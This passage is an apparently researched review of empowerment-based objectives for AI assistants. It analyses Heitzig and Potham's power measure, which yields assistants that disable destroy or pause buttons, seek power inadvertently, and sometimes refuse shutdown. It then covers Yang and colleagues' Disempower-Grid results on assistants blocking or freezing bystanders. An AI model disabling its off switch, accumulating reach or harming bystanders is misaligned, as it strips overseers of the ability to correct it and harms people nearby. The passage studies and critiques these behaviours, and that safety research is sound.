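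power(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals the user can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. Ignoring delay, a user who can attain any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the user has 0 bits. Power can be negative. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes whatever the user does, the sum is 0.5 and the user has −1 bit.

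An unreliable assistant therefore adds little. Suppose the user can attain two goals alone and six through the assistant. If the assistant always obeys, the sum is 2 + 6 = 8, or 3 bits. If it carries out only half of its orders, the sum is 2 + 6 × 0.25 = 3.5, or 1.81 bits.

The measure depends on which goals are listed. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, an assistant gave the user a board of useless switches because the switches produced so many different outcomes. A goal-based assistant would have no reason to do this if the list contained only the user's four possible goals, but the problem would return if the list included every setting of the switches as a separate goal.

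To turn power into a reward, Heitzig and Potham convert it back into an effective number of goals, N = 2^power. For a single user and the simplest choice of parameters, the reward at each step is −1/N. Going from one goal to two raises the reward from −1 to −0.5, while going from 100 to 101 raises it by about 0.0001. The assistant therefore gains the most from adding a goal when the user has very few. When there are several people, the full objective also favours those with the least power.

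The assistant then estimates Q(a), the discounted sum of future rewards if it takes action a. It chooses actions by soft maximization, which means that it takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one:

probability of a is proportional to (−Q(a))^(−β)

Suppose two actions have Q values of −1 and −2. With β = 5, the better action is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely, so the assistant chooses it 97 percent of the time. With β = 1, it does so 67 percent of the time. Heitzig and Potham want β to be finite because the measure will probably miss some aspects of power, and an assistant that fully maximized the measure might sacrifice those aspects.

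### Promises that limit the assistant

An assistant with this objective has a reason to give up some of its own freedom. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, a user wants either task A or task B done. The assistant can do one of them immediately or wait for the user to press one of two buttons. If it waits, it can first make a binding promise about what each button does. The table shows the result for a perfectly rational user, with ζ = 2.

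| What the assistant does | Chance the user gets A if they want A | Chance the user gets B if they want B | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A straight away | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Waits, with a secret plan for each button | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| Promises A for button 1 and B for button 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

With a secret plan, the assistant would respond differently to each button, but the user would have to guess which to press. The promise removes the guesswork but narrows the assistant's reach, since the assistant can no longer respond to button 1 by doing B. The promise is still worthwhile even if the user sometimes presses the wrong button. With ζ = 2, it beats doing A straight away as long as the user presses the right button more than about 71 percent of the time.

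In the 2025 paper, this incentive arises partly because the assistant assumes the user expects it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage promises and don't consider it realistic.

The 2026 paper relies on a weaker assumption, that the user thinks the assistant might take any action it hasn't ruled out. Its assistant always takes the best action and could promise at the start to follow any fixed plan. If there is one perfectly rational user, whose goals don't depend on whether the assistant makes a promise, it is optimal for the assistant to promise whatever it would have done anyway. The promise doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, but it lets the user plan around that behaviour correctly.

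That result does not show whether the promised behaviour is safe. If the assistant would have disabled its destroy button anyway, it could promise to do that. A binding promise also prevents it from correcting a plan based on a mistaken model of the user. Heitzig and Potham add that a complicated plan would usually be impossible to explain in full. If there are only a few buttons, they suggest that the assistant label each with a different plan and choose the plans that together best cover the user's possible goals.

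### A key, a door and a clear path

Heitzig and Potham (2025) also tested the objective in a small grid world. A locked door separated a simulated user from a goal cell, and only the assistant could fetch the key and open the door. The assistant had no information about which cell the user wanted to reach, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal.

The program first learned how the user would move towards each possible goal. It then kept that model fixed and trained the assistant to increase the user's power, with ζ = 2, β = 5 and a discount factor of 0.99. In all five training runs, the assistant fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

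The last move, stepping out of the doorway, matters because an assistant standing there would block the user as effectively as a locked door. If the user could reach 5 cells before the door opened and 20 once it was open and the assistant had stepped aside, their power would rise from 2.32 to 4.32 bits, ignoring delay.

The assistant picked up a key because it was useful to the user, and it gave up a position where it could have controlled the user's movements. Five successful runs in one small layout show that the method can work. They don't show whether the assistant would defend the key if someone tried to take it, or collect a second key that opened nothing the user needed. The runs also gave nobody a way to switch the assistant off, so the evidence on whether it would resist comes from a calculation.

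### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham (2026) consider an assistant with two buttons. One lets the user pause and restart it, and the other destroys it permanently. The assistant decides whether each button works. The user can attain y goals in the rest of the world with the assistant's help and a smaller number, x, without it. Pausing and destroying the assistant also count as possible goals for the user, so a working button gives the user extra power.

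The analysis assumes one user and an assistant that always takes the action with the highest expected score. The assistant believes that whenever the buttons work, the user will want it paused with probability p at each step and will destroy it with probability q. Those probabilities don't depend on how well it has behaved.

For most values of these quantities, the assistant disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently, but leaves the pause button working, because a pause only interrupts that help. It disables both buttons if it expects too many pauses or if the user would lose too much during each one.

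Heitzig and Potham consider a case where the user can attain 100 goals with the assistant and 90 without. A working pause button adds one goal, which raises the assistant's reward by 1/100 − 1/101 = 0.0001 per step. Each step of a pause leaves the user with 91 goals and lowers the reward by 1/91 − 1/101 = 0.0011. The assistant therefore keeps the pause button working only if it expects to be paused for fewer than about one step in eleven.

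The limit is much lower when the user relies more on the assistant. If the user could reach only 20 goals without it, each step of a pause would mean a loss of 0.038, and the assistant would disable the button unless the chance of a pause was below about 0.3 percent per step.

The 2025 paper makes the assistant look more tolerant than this. For a user with 100 goals and a 1 percent chance per step of using each button, it concludes that the assistant disables both buttons only if the user could attain about one goal without the assistant. But its calculation leaves out the chance that the user destroys the assistant while it is running. With the formulas from the 2026 paper, the limit is about 49 goals. So the assistant would prevent even a pause if the user would lose slightly more than half of their goals during the pause.

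Leaving the destroy button working is harder to justify. In this example, the assistant never does so if there is a 1 percent chance per step that the user presses it. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the assistant leaves both buttons working only if the user could still attain at least 92 of the 100 goals without the assistant.

These limits also depend on how many goals a button adds. The text of the 2026 paper says each button adds one bit, which would double the number of goals, because the user could combine every other goal with having the assistant running or paused. But the formulas add only one goal. If a pause button really doubled the number, an assistant whose user had 100 goals with it and 20 without it would tolerate about a 25 percent chance of being paused, instead of 0.3 percent. The formulas also assume short pauses, since a paused assistant stays paused for another step only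 with probability p. An assistant that expected the user to pause it for months would treat the pause button more like the destroy button.

### An illustration with bits

A calculation simpler than Heitzig and Potham's model can illustrate the trade-off. The assistant's score is the discounted sum of the user's bits, with a discount factor of 0.95. The user has 3 bits per step with the assistant and 1 bit without it. A working button adds 1 bit.

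If the assistant disables the button, the user has 3 bits at every step, for a total of 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60.

Suppose it leaves a destroy button working, and the user presses it with probability q at each step. The user has 4 bits while the assistant survives. After its destruction, the user has 1 bit per step forever, worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The total, V, satisfies

V = 4 + 0.95 · [(1 − q) · V + q · 20]

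which gives V = (4 + 19q)/(0.05 + 0.95q). With q = 1 percent, V is about 70, so the assistant leaves the button working. With q = 5 percent, V is about 51, so it disables the button. The two choices are equally good when q is about 2.6 percent.

A pause button is different. Suppose each pause lasts one step, during which the user has 2 bits, one from what they can do alone and one from the working button. If the user presses the button 5 percent of the time, the total is about 78, well above 60. The assistant would leave this button working even if the user pressed it at every opportunity.

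In both cases, disabling a button takes an option away from the user now to give them more options later. It also increases the assistant's own reach, because the assistant can keep operating against the user's wishes. The score does not directly reward that reach.

Whether the assistant leaves the destroy button working depends on how useful it estimates itself to be. The table shows the highest chance of destruction per step at which it would leave the button working.

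| Bits per step the assistant believes it adds | Highest tolerated chance per step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5% |
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 1.3% |

An assistant that overestimates its usefulness will therefore resist being switched off too much. Suppose it adds 1 bit but estimates that it adds 2, and the chance that the user destroys it is 4 percent per step. It disables the button, and the user gets 2 bits per step, worth 40 in total. With the button working, the user would have had about 43, so the assistant has reduced the quantity it was trying to increase.

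People are also most likely to destroy an assistant when something has gone wrong with it, which is when its estimate of its own usefulness is least reliable. But in this calculation and in Heitzig and Potham's, q is a fixed number, so the assistant learns nothing about its performance when someone presses the button. An assistant that treated an attempt to destroy it as evidence against its own estimate would have more reason to allow the attempt.

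An assistant more strongly resists being switched off when it gives more weight to the help it could provide later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant that believes it adds 2 bits tolerates a chance of only 0.5 percent per step, instead of 2.6 percent. This supports part of Salge and Polani's conjecture, namely that an assistant that looks far enough ahead will protect itself even if its objective counts only human empowerment.

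Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant will sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. They question whether this is undesirable, since it happens only when refusing increases human power. But the assistant relies on its own estimate of human power when it refuses. If that estimate is wrong, it will still refuse, and the user may have no working off button to correct it.

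### Power gained by accident

An assistant can also gain reach that it doesn't need for helping anyone. Heitzig and Potham warn of this "inadvertent power seeking". For example, if an assistant does research and tells people everything it finds, some of the findings may make sense only to the assistant, so it gains more from the research than people do, even though they benefit too.

Their 2025 paper illustrates this with a row of boxes that only the assistant can open. Each contains switches that control different parts of the world. The user can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the assistant can read the others. The assistant can't talk, so it can't explain them. It opens a box, gives the user the switches whose labels the user can read, and moves on to the next box.

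The assistant gives the user the readable switches and keeps the others, because handing those over would take time and wouldn't help the user. Suppose each box has ten switches, four of them readable. After five boxes, the user has 20 switches and the assistant has 30. The assistant has no reason to use its 30 switches unless it must flip them to get the next box. In that case, it will change the parts of the world they control, without knowing what the user would want, so that it can give the user more switches.

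Soft maximization gives every available action at least a small probability, so if some switches could destroy the world, the assistant might flip one. As such switches become more common from box to box, the expected damage from opening another box eventually outweighs the benefit. A smaller β makes the assistant stop sooner, because it expects to make more mistakes, but also makes it more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest using a small β when the assistant plans and a larger one when it acts, so that it prepares for more mistakes than it makes.

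In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham reply that it is debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if human power rises along with its own. A user with 20 switches is better off than one with none, but the reply is convincing only while the assistant keeps its objective and its model of people remains accurate. If either fails, someone has to use the 20 parts of the world that the user controls to stop an assistant that controls 30. The score doesn't reflect this imbalance, because it counts what the user can do and not what the assistant could do to stop them.

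The gap in the example also depends on the assistant being unable to talk. If it could easily explain its switches, the user could ask it to flip them, and its objective would reward the explanation. Heitzig and Potham expect such assistants to improve communication with people, but the reason they give is that an assistant could then ask for confirmation and make commitments. Better communication wouldn't help with abilities that people can't understand even after an explanation, as in the research example.

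### Planning for failure

Heitzig and Potham propose making the assistant plan as if there were a fixed chance at each step that it will stop working, temporarily or permanently. It would then have less reason to make people depend on it, because it would expect them to have to manage without it at some point.

This also makes the assistant more willing to accept being destroyed. In the illustration with bits, suppose it assumes a 5 percent chance per step of breaking down for good. Its future help is then worth less, so it leaves the destroy button working up to a chance of about 5.4 percent per step instead of 2.6 percent. The assumed chance of failure is fixed, so the assistant can't lower it by making backups or guarding its power supply. The assumption therefore gives it no new reason to do either.

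In a stronger version, the assistant assumes that it might become corrupted and start to minimize human power. It would then have a reason to keep the destroy button working and leave tools in the user's hands, as protection against its future self. If the designers set the assumed failure rate too low, the assistant would still disable the button, and if they set it very high, it would hardly plan to help at all. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested either version in an experiment.

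## When does helping one person take options away from others?

Heitzig and Potham's calculations about off buttons concern the person an assistant serves. Other people in the room may have no off button, and the assistant may move a box out of the user's path and into theirs.

Yang, Cakmak, Zhang and Kleiman-Weiner studied how often helping one person takes options away from another in small simulated worlds. When they rewarded an assistant only for the user's empowerment, it lowered a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 percent of randomly generated layouts, depending on what it could do. An assistant that worked towards the user's goal lowered the bystander's empowerment in 49 to 96 percent.

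### From caregiving to a blocked hallway

The project began with a conference abstract about care, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. In it, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) observed that carers often want to increase someone's general independence, not just help with one task. Empowerment suits that aim, but people usually receive care among relatives and other carers, and the researchers reported that increasing one person's empowerment may inadvertently reduce other people's.

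In November 2025, the same three researchers published a full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which introduced Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal, and neither reward depends on the other. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' game of tag, by contrast, the opponents could succeed only at the user's expense.

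Yang and colleagues first tested layouts they had designed by hand. In one, the user starts trapped in a corner, and the bystander uses a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time. The assistant learned to push a box to its right, which helped the user but shut the bystander in the hallway. Moving aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back, but it never did.

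Limiting the assistant's abilities didn't prevent the harm. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less, yet disempowered the bystander about as much. An assistant with no body, which could move any box in the grid, also disempowered the bystander. These results held for all four objectives tested, each based on the user's empowerment or choice.

They then made 110 variations of the hallway layout by moving the goals and a key. In 106 of them, the user's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box into the gap. They concluded that the harm came from how the assistant could rearrange the space, since it occurred whether or not the user and the bystander shared a goal.

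However, all 110 variations had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so although they show that the result doesn't depend on where the goals are, they don't show how common such hallways are. The current version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, addresses this with randomly generated layouts and adds a formal definition and a theorem.

### Measuring the bystander's loss

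To decide whether an assistant has reduced a bystander's options, one has to ask what those options would otherwise have been. Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same environment, with the same user and bystander:

disempowerment = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander relative to the reference if J_B is lower with the trained assistant than with the reference.

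For example, suppose the bystander averages 1 bit per step with the reference assistant and 0.6 bits with the trained one. Over an episode of 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 39.5 and 23.7 bits, so the disempowerment is 15.8 bits.

The measure depends on influence, so it also detects losses that a count of reachable places would miss, such as when an assistant carries a bystander between rooms at random.

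### When small losses add up

To describe how such losses arise, Yang and colleagues define a trade-off action as a single action that raises the user's empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, where both thresholds are above zero. To include later effects, they calculate each person's total empowerment if the trained assistant takes the action and then carries on as usual, and subtract the total that would follow from the same state if the reference assistant were in charge.

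The word "trade-off" can mislead because the comparison is with the reference assistant, not the best alternative. Pushing the box into the hallway can count as a trade-off action even though another action would have helped the user just as much without reducing the bystander's options.

A single trade-off action needn't leave the bystander worse off overall, since the assistant may do other things that help. What matters is how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does. Yang and colleagues call this excess the trade-off mass, η:

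η = Σ over states s of d(s) · [P_trained(trade-off action in s) − P_reference(trade-off action in s)]

Here d(s) is the discounted number of times the trained assistant visits state s. If the difference in brackets is negative, it counts as zero.

Their theorem gives a condition under which the bystander loses overall. If all the bystander's gains outside these actions come to at most ε, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever

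η · δ_B > ε

Suppose the trained assistant makes the equivalent of 10 visits to states where a trade-off action is available. It takes such an action 70 percent of the time, and the reference assistant would do so 20 percent of the time, so the trade-off mass is 10 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 5. If the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each action, the losses total at least 5 × 0.2 = 1 bit. If gains elsewhere are at most 0.6 bits, the bystander's net loss is at least 0.4 bits by this calculation.

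### How much does the theorem explain?

The theorem amounts to little more than the statement that a bystander ends up worse off if their losses exceed their gains. The user's gain, δ_U, only determines which actions count as trade-offs. An assistant that harmed the bystander through clumsiness, without helping anyone, would cause the same loss.

A designer also can't use the theorem to predict which assistants will cause harm before training them, because η depends on how often the trained assistant takes trade-off actions. After training, the designer could measure the bystander's loss directly. Yang and colleagues come closer to an explanation when they point to bottlenecks that the assistant controls. A designer can look for a narrow passage and a movable box before training the assistant.

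Adding up the losses from several actions can also count the same harm more than once, because the loss from each action already includes everything that happens later. Suppose it takes two pushes to close a corridor, both pushes help the user, and the bystander loses 1 bit in total when the corridor closes. The reference assistant never pushes. The first push counts as a loss of 1 bit, because the trained assistant will then make the second, and the second push also counts as 1 bit. Ignoring discounting, η · δ_B is 2 bits, twice the real loss.

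This can make the conclusion false. If the same assistant had given the bystander a benefit of 1.5 bits before the first push, the theorem's condition would hold, since 2 is greater than 1.5, but the bystander would finish 0.5 bits ahead.

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, avoids the double counting. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a paper on learning by imitation, gives a version for episodes of fixed length. Adapted to discounted totals and applied to the bystander, it becomes

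J_B(reference) − J_B(trained) = Σ over s of d(s) · Σ over a of [P_reference(a in s) − P_trained(a in s)] · Q_reference(s, a)

Q_reference(s, a) is the bystander's total empowerment if the assistant takes action a and the reference assistant then takes over. In the corridor, the first push now counts as no loss, because the reference assistant wouldn't make the second one. The second push counts as a loss of 1 bit, so the sum equals the real loss.

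The lemma assumes that each state has a fixed score. Effective empowerment breaks this assumption, because what a bystander can do in a given state depends partly on how the assistant will behave next. A bystander facing an open door has less influence if the assistant would step into the doorway whenever the bystander approached. An exact account would need another term for these changes in score.

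### How Disempower-Grid works

The experiments in the current version use 5 × 5 grids with walls and boxes. A user or bystander can't enter a cell that contains a box. Some assistants have a body, so they have to walk up to a box to move it, and they can block people's way themselves. Others have no body and can move any box from anywhere. The most capable assistant can also freeze the bystander in place for a while.

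A program generated 100 layouts for each condition. It put the user in a spot with few free neighbouring cells and placed boxes next to them. It kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path and rejected any layout in which the bystander couldn't reach their goal. So the user usually had a lot to gain from the start, and the bystander had something to lose. The rates measure how often harm occurs in layouts like these, and would probably differ in rooms where everyone can already move freely.

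The user and the bystander each follow a path planner, which finds a short route to their current goal. When one of them arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. The assistant learns over 1.25 million steps, in 50-step episodes. The reference assistant picks its actions at random.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment receives the user's estimated empowerment at every step. To estimate a person's empowerment over the next three steps, a program simulates many short runs for each action open to that person. In each run, the person takes the action and then moves at random, while everyone else moves at random throughout. The program records the person's final position and calculates how much information the first action gives about it.

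This is narrower than the paper's definition, which covers all three actions in the sequence. On a large open grid with five equally likely actions (four moves and standing still), the three actions together give 4.25 bits of information about the person's final position. The first action alone gives 0.71 bits, because the two random actions that follow make its effect harder to detect.

The estimate also ignores the assistant's policy and treats the assistant as one more agent moving at random. It therefore measures how open a person's surroundings are, not how the trained assistant will respond to that person. If an assistant followed a bystander and kept stepping in front of them, it would lower the estimate only through the positions it occupied. One benefit of ignoring the policy is that each state has a fixed score, so the performance difference lemma applies exactly.

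### How often bystanders lost out

The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander. The conditions are ordered from the least capable assistant to the most capable, which can freeze the bystander.

| Assistant's objective | 1 (least capable) | 2 | 3 | 4 (most capable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the user's empowerment | 43% | 56% | 31% | 27% |
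| Goal inference | 49% | 61% | 58% | 96% |

The objective made little difference to the less capable assistants. The gaps of 6 and 5 percentage points in the first two conditions are small enough to be due to chance. The gaps of 27 points in the third condition and 69 in the fourth are far too large for that.

With 100 layouts, a rate near 30 percent has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The fall from 31 to 27 percent under empowerment maximization is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the ability to freeze made that assistant safer. The fall from 56 to 31 percent is much larger than the margin. More ability doesn't always mean more harm, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the right objective can let a more capable assistant help the user while doing less unintended harm to the bystander.

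Goal inference probably does badly here because of its objective rather than wrong guesses about the goal. In the paper's appendix, an assistant that maximizes the user's chance of reaching the goal can see the goal, yet its rates are still high. Its objective rewards anything that gets the user to the goal and gives no weight to what happens to the bystander.

The rates have two other limits. First, the definition counts any difference above zero as disempowerment, so the rates don't measure how much the bystanders lost, and errors in the estimates could change the result either way when an assistant makes almost no difference. Second, an assistant could have a low rate because it rarely did anything, so choosing between the objectives would also require comparing how much each assistant helped the user.

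### Four ways to lose options

Yang and colleagues saw assistants disempower bystanders in four ways.

An assistant with a body may stand on the bystander's goal because it doesn't know where that goal is. Empowerment can badly understate this harm. If a bystander can reach any of 20 cells with equal ease, losing one lowers their empowerment by only 0.07 bits (log₂ 20 − log₂ 19). But if that cell is the goal, the bystander can't earn any reward until the assistant moves.

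An assistant may also create a bottleneck, as in the hallway, by moving a box away from the user and into a passage that someone else needs. A 5 × 5 grid has few places to put a box, so clearing one person's way easily blocks another's. The bystander's estimated loss may be small at first if they are far from the passage, because the estimate covers only the next three steps. The loss appears when they are close enough for the closed passage to limit where they could be in three steps.

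Sometimes the assistant leaves the bystander trapped. It could easily let the bystander out once the user is free, but this would take time and usually add nothing to the user's score. Someone who thinks harm requires an action might hesitate to call this harm. It still counts as disempowerment if the reference assistant, which moves boxes at random, would sometimes have let the bystander out.

Freezing a bystander is the most direct way to take away their options, and it doesn't require moving the boxes around them. In the earlier version of the experiments, each freeze lasted four steps. A bystander at the start of a freeze can't affect where they will be three steps later, so their empowerment over that horizon is zero.

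### Why would an assistant freeze someone?

None of the assistant's four objectives mentions freezing, but in the earlier version's hand-designed layout, the assistant froze the bystander more and more often as training went on under all of them. The more it used the freeze, the higher the user's empowerment was and the lower the bystander's. A frozen bystander is easier for the user to work around than one who can move into the way.

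In the random layouts of the current version, maximizing empowerment reduced freezing. This is compatible with the earlier result because that result comes from a single layout, where holding the bystander still may have been unusually useful.

One hypothesis for the reduction is that freezing the bystander does little for the user's empowerment. If the bystander is too far away to get in the user's way within three steps, freezing them adds nothing to the user's score. If the bystander is close, freezing them can turn them into an obstacle, much like a box. Freezing also uses a step in which the assistant could have moved a real box away from the user.

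An assistant that works towards a known goal, by contrast, can tell which cells the user is about to cross and freeze the bystander just before they enter one. It is penalized for even a short delay to the user, so a freeze that saves the user one step is worthwhile. This would fit the 96 percent rate under goal inference. One could test this explanation by comparing layouts where the bystander's and user's routes cross with layouts where they don't. If it is correct, the assistant should freeze the bystander mostly in layouts where the routes cross.

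### Compared with what?

All these rates are based on comparing the trained assistant with one that acts at random. A different baseline could reverse the result for the same assistant. The figures below, invented to illustrate this, show a bystander's average empowerment per step.

| Bystander's starting position | Idle assistant | Random assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to move | 2 bits | 1.2 bits | 1.5 bits |
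| Shut in by boxes | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |

In the first row, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander compared with an idle assistant, but not compared with a random one, which pushes boxes into the bystander's way by accident. In the second row, it disempowers the bystander compared with the random assistant but not the idle one, because the random assistant sometimes frees the bystander by luck, while the other two never do.

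The random reference also changes with the assistant's abilities. A randomly acting assistant that can move any box disturbs the room more than one that has to walk to each box, and one that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so. This leaves the bystander with less to lose by comparison, so part of the drop from 56 percent to 31 and 27 percent may reflect a worse reference rather than a less harmful assistant. It can't explain the difference between the objectives, because both were compared with the same reference in each condition.

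Researchers who study side effects have considered other baselines. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three: the state of the world when the agent started, what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and what would have happened if it had done nothing at the latest step only. The starting state is a poor baseline for bystanders because they move around on their own. If a bystander walked into a dead end without anyone's influence, the assistant would get the blame.

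Doing nothing isn't always safe, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out, though it seems a more natural baseline. For instance, an assistant that has just stopped in a doorway blocks it by doing nothing. If staying there is the baseline, the measure won't register any harm to the people waiting on the other side.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm relative to a default action or policy that suits the case. One might compare a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent doctor's decisions with standard clinical practice. By analogy, the right reference for a robot in a hospital corridor might be a considerate porter, who would move the same trolley but park it against the wall. Comparing the robot with a random or idle machine would set a much lower standard.

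They also show that averages can hide harm. They describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments under which 80 percent of patients survive. The first cures 60 percent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 percent and kills the rest, half of whom would have recovered without it. Only the second treatment harms anyone, and it harms one patient in ten.

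Yang and colleagues' measure is a difference between averages, so a bystander's gains can cancel out their losses. Suppose an assistant gives the bystander 1 extra bit in half of all episodes and takes 1 bit away in the other half. The average disempowerment is zero, although the bystander loses options in half the episodes. Richens and colleagues would count losses separately from gains and let a designer give the losses extra weight.

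### Small rooms and people who don't adapt

The small grids probably make conflict more common. Three agents and several boxes share 25 cells, some of which are walls, so they are always close together. A warehouse or a large house has more places to put things, so an assistant could more often help one person without affecting another. But real buildings also have bottlenecks, such as doors and lifts. Yang and colleagues suggest there are similar bottlenecks outside physical space, which the grids don't test. For example, an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

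The short horizon could bias the results in either direction. Closing a passage far from the bystander has no immediate effect on the estimate, even if it cuts off most of the places the bystander will later want to go. But a box that briefly blocks the bystander's way lowers the estimate at once, even if an equally good route is only a few steps longer.

The bystanders also do less to protect themselves than people would. They plan for their current goal and don't learn from what the assistant has done to them before. They can't push a box aside, ask the assistant to move, or complain to the user. Yang and colleagues chose fixed behaviour to show that disempowerment can arise even in the simplest setting.

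Real behaviour could change the results in either direction. Someone who can move the box back loses little, and a user who hears complaints might switch the assistant off. But people may also adapt by giving up. If a hospital patient learns that a nurse's robot usually blocks the corridor in the afternoon, they may stop going out then, even on days when the corridor is clear. On those days, a measure that assumes random movement would show no loss, but effective empowerment calculated from the patient's actual behaviour would fall.

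### Side effect or lasting control?

In most of these cases, the bystander's loss is a by-product. The assistant moves a box into a hallway because the user needs the space, and the box blocks someone else's way. If another place were equally good for the user, the assistant would earn no extra reward for choosing the hallway. Freezing a bystander can be different, because stopping them may be the means of helping the user.

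Neither kind of restriction necessarily adds to the assistant's own reach. The experiments fixed most of that reach in advance. An assistant that could move any box at the start of an episode could still move any box at the end, whatever happened to the bystander. It had no tools or permissions to collect and no off button to disable.

A restriction can still last a long time. Bystanders can't move boxes, so a box in the hallway stays there until the assistant moves it. The assistant then controls whether the bystander can pass, even if it never uses that power and earns no reward for having it. Similarly, 13 four-step freezes would be enough to hold a bystander still for an entire 50-step episode, unless the rules limited how often the assistant could use them.

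Yang and colleagues connect their results to the larger worry that AI agents could gradually erode people's ability to influence the world, or concentrate power in a few hands, without malicious intent. Disempower-Grid supports part of this, since its assistants restricted bystanders without being rewarded for it. It doesn't show an assistant accumulating control across episodes, because each episode starts afresh.

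A test for lasting control would have to let the assistant keep something between episodes, such as a master key that locks or unlocks any door, including doors the user never goes through. If the assistant took the key only when a locked door blocked the user and put it back afterwards, the bystander's losses would be side effects of helping the user. If it kept the key after the user no longer needed it, or locked doors to stop the bystander from taking it back, it would be protecting its own reach.

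## Can the objective be rewritten so that other people keep their options?

The assistants in Disempower-Grid received no reward for leaving a bystander's options alone, so an obvious remedy is to include those options in the objective. Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Heitzig and Potham instead use a formula that combines everyone's power and gives the most weight to whoever has the least.

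Adding bystanders' options to the user's in the objective helped bystanders in about half of the layouts where the assistant had harmed them, but users earned less. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more protection to people with little power, but their only experiment had a single simulated person. Neither objective limits what the assistant itself can do.

### Adding the bystander's empowerment

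Yang and colleagues replaced the assistant's objective with

J_U + J_B

where J_U and J_B are the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode. This gives the assistant a reason to avoid needless harm. Suppose pushing a box into a hallway leaves the user with 2 bits and the bystander with 0, while stepping aside leaves both with 2. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment has no preference. With the sum, stepping aside scores 4 and pushing the box scores 2.

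The assistant will still take 1 bit from the bystander to give the user 1.5, and it will also do the reverse.

The test used the 110 variations of the hallway layout. This layout is a demanding test of the remedy because an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the variations (96 percent), a much higher rate than in the random layouts.

The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and had no statistically significant effect in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward than with the original assistant, and the user earned significantly less. Yang and colleagues don't say how much less. In the one layout they illustrate, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

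The baseline for the 52 percent is also unspecified. If it is the original assistant, some of these bystanders may have gained empowerment and still ended up with less than a random assistant would have left them.

Yang and colleagues call the user's loss evidence of a fundamental trade-off. But in the original hallway, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by moving aside, so the room's layout didn't make anyone's loss unavoidable. The loss may come from the equal weights, which reward the assistant for spending time on the bystander whenever that gains more bits. Repeating the test with a lower weight on J_B would help settle this.

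### What "joint empowerment" originally meant

Yang and colleagues call their sum joint empowerment and credit it to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. That paper defines joint empowerment differently, as the influence of everyone's actions taken together:

joint empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(a₁, …, aₙ; S′)

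Here a₁ to aₙ are the actions of n agents, and S′ is the next state. A lamp with a switch at each end of a staircase shows the difference. Flipping either switch changes the light. If each person can rely on the other not to touch their switch, each has 1 bit of empowerment and the sum is 2 bits. If both flip their switches at random half the time, neither can control the light and the sum is 0. Joint empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because together they could always choose whether the light is on.

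An assistant that maximized joint empowerment would therefore have no reason to fix the second situation. It could also earn reward for its own reach if the designer counted it as part of the team, because the formula covers all the agents in a team. An assistant that could bring about any of eight outcomes would then score 3 bits even with both people locked in their rooms.

This matters less in the tasks the measure was designed for, where all the agents share one reward. In one task, three simulated agents had to spread out over three landmarks. Adding joint empowerment to the reward cut collisions from 53.3 to 13.3 percent and raised the success rate from 80.5 to 95.9 percent. With three simulated cars at road junctions, collisions fell from 12.7 to 5.6 percent. Van der Heiden and colleagues explain that agents with this reward avoid positions where they have little room to manoeuvre.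 The measure helped the agents coordinate in these tasks, but none of them had aims that conflicted with another's.

### Robots that leave pedestrians room

Robot navigation comes closer to the bystander problem, because the robot has its own destination and the pedestrians have theirs. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot with the reward

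(1 − β) · pedestrians' empowerment + β · task reward

Under the task reward, the robot gains points for arriving and loses points for hitting people or coming too close to them. The weight β was set to 0.25 because that value worked best in tests.

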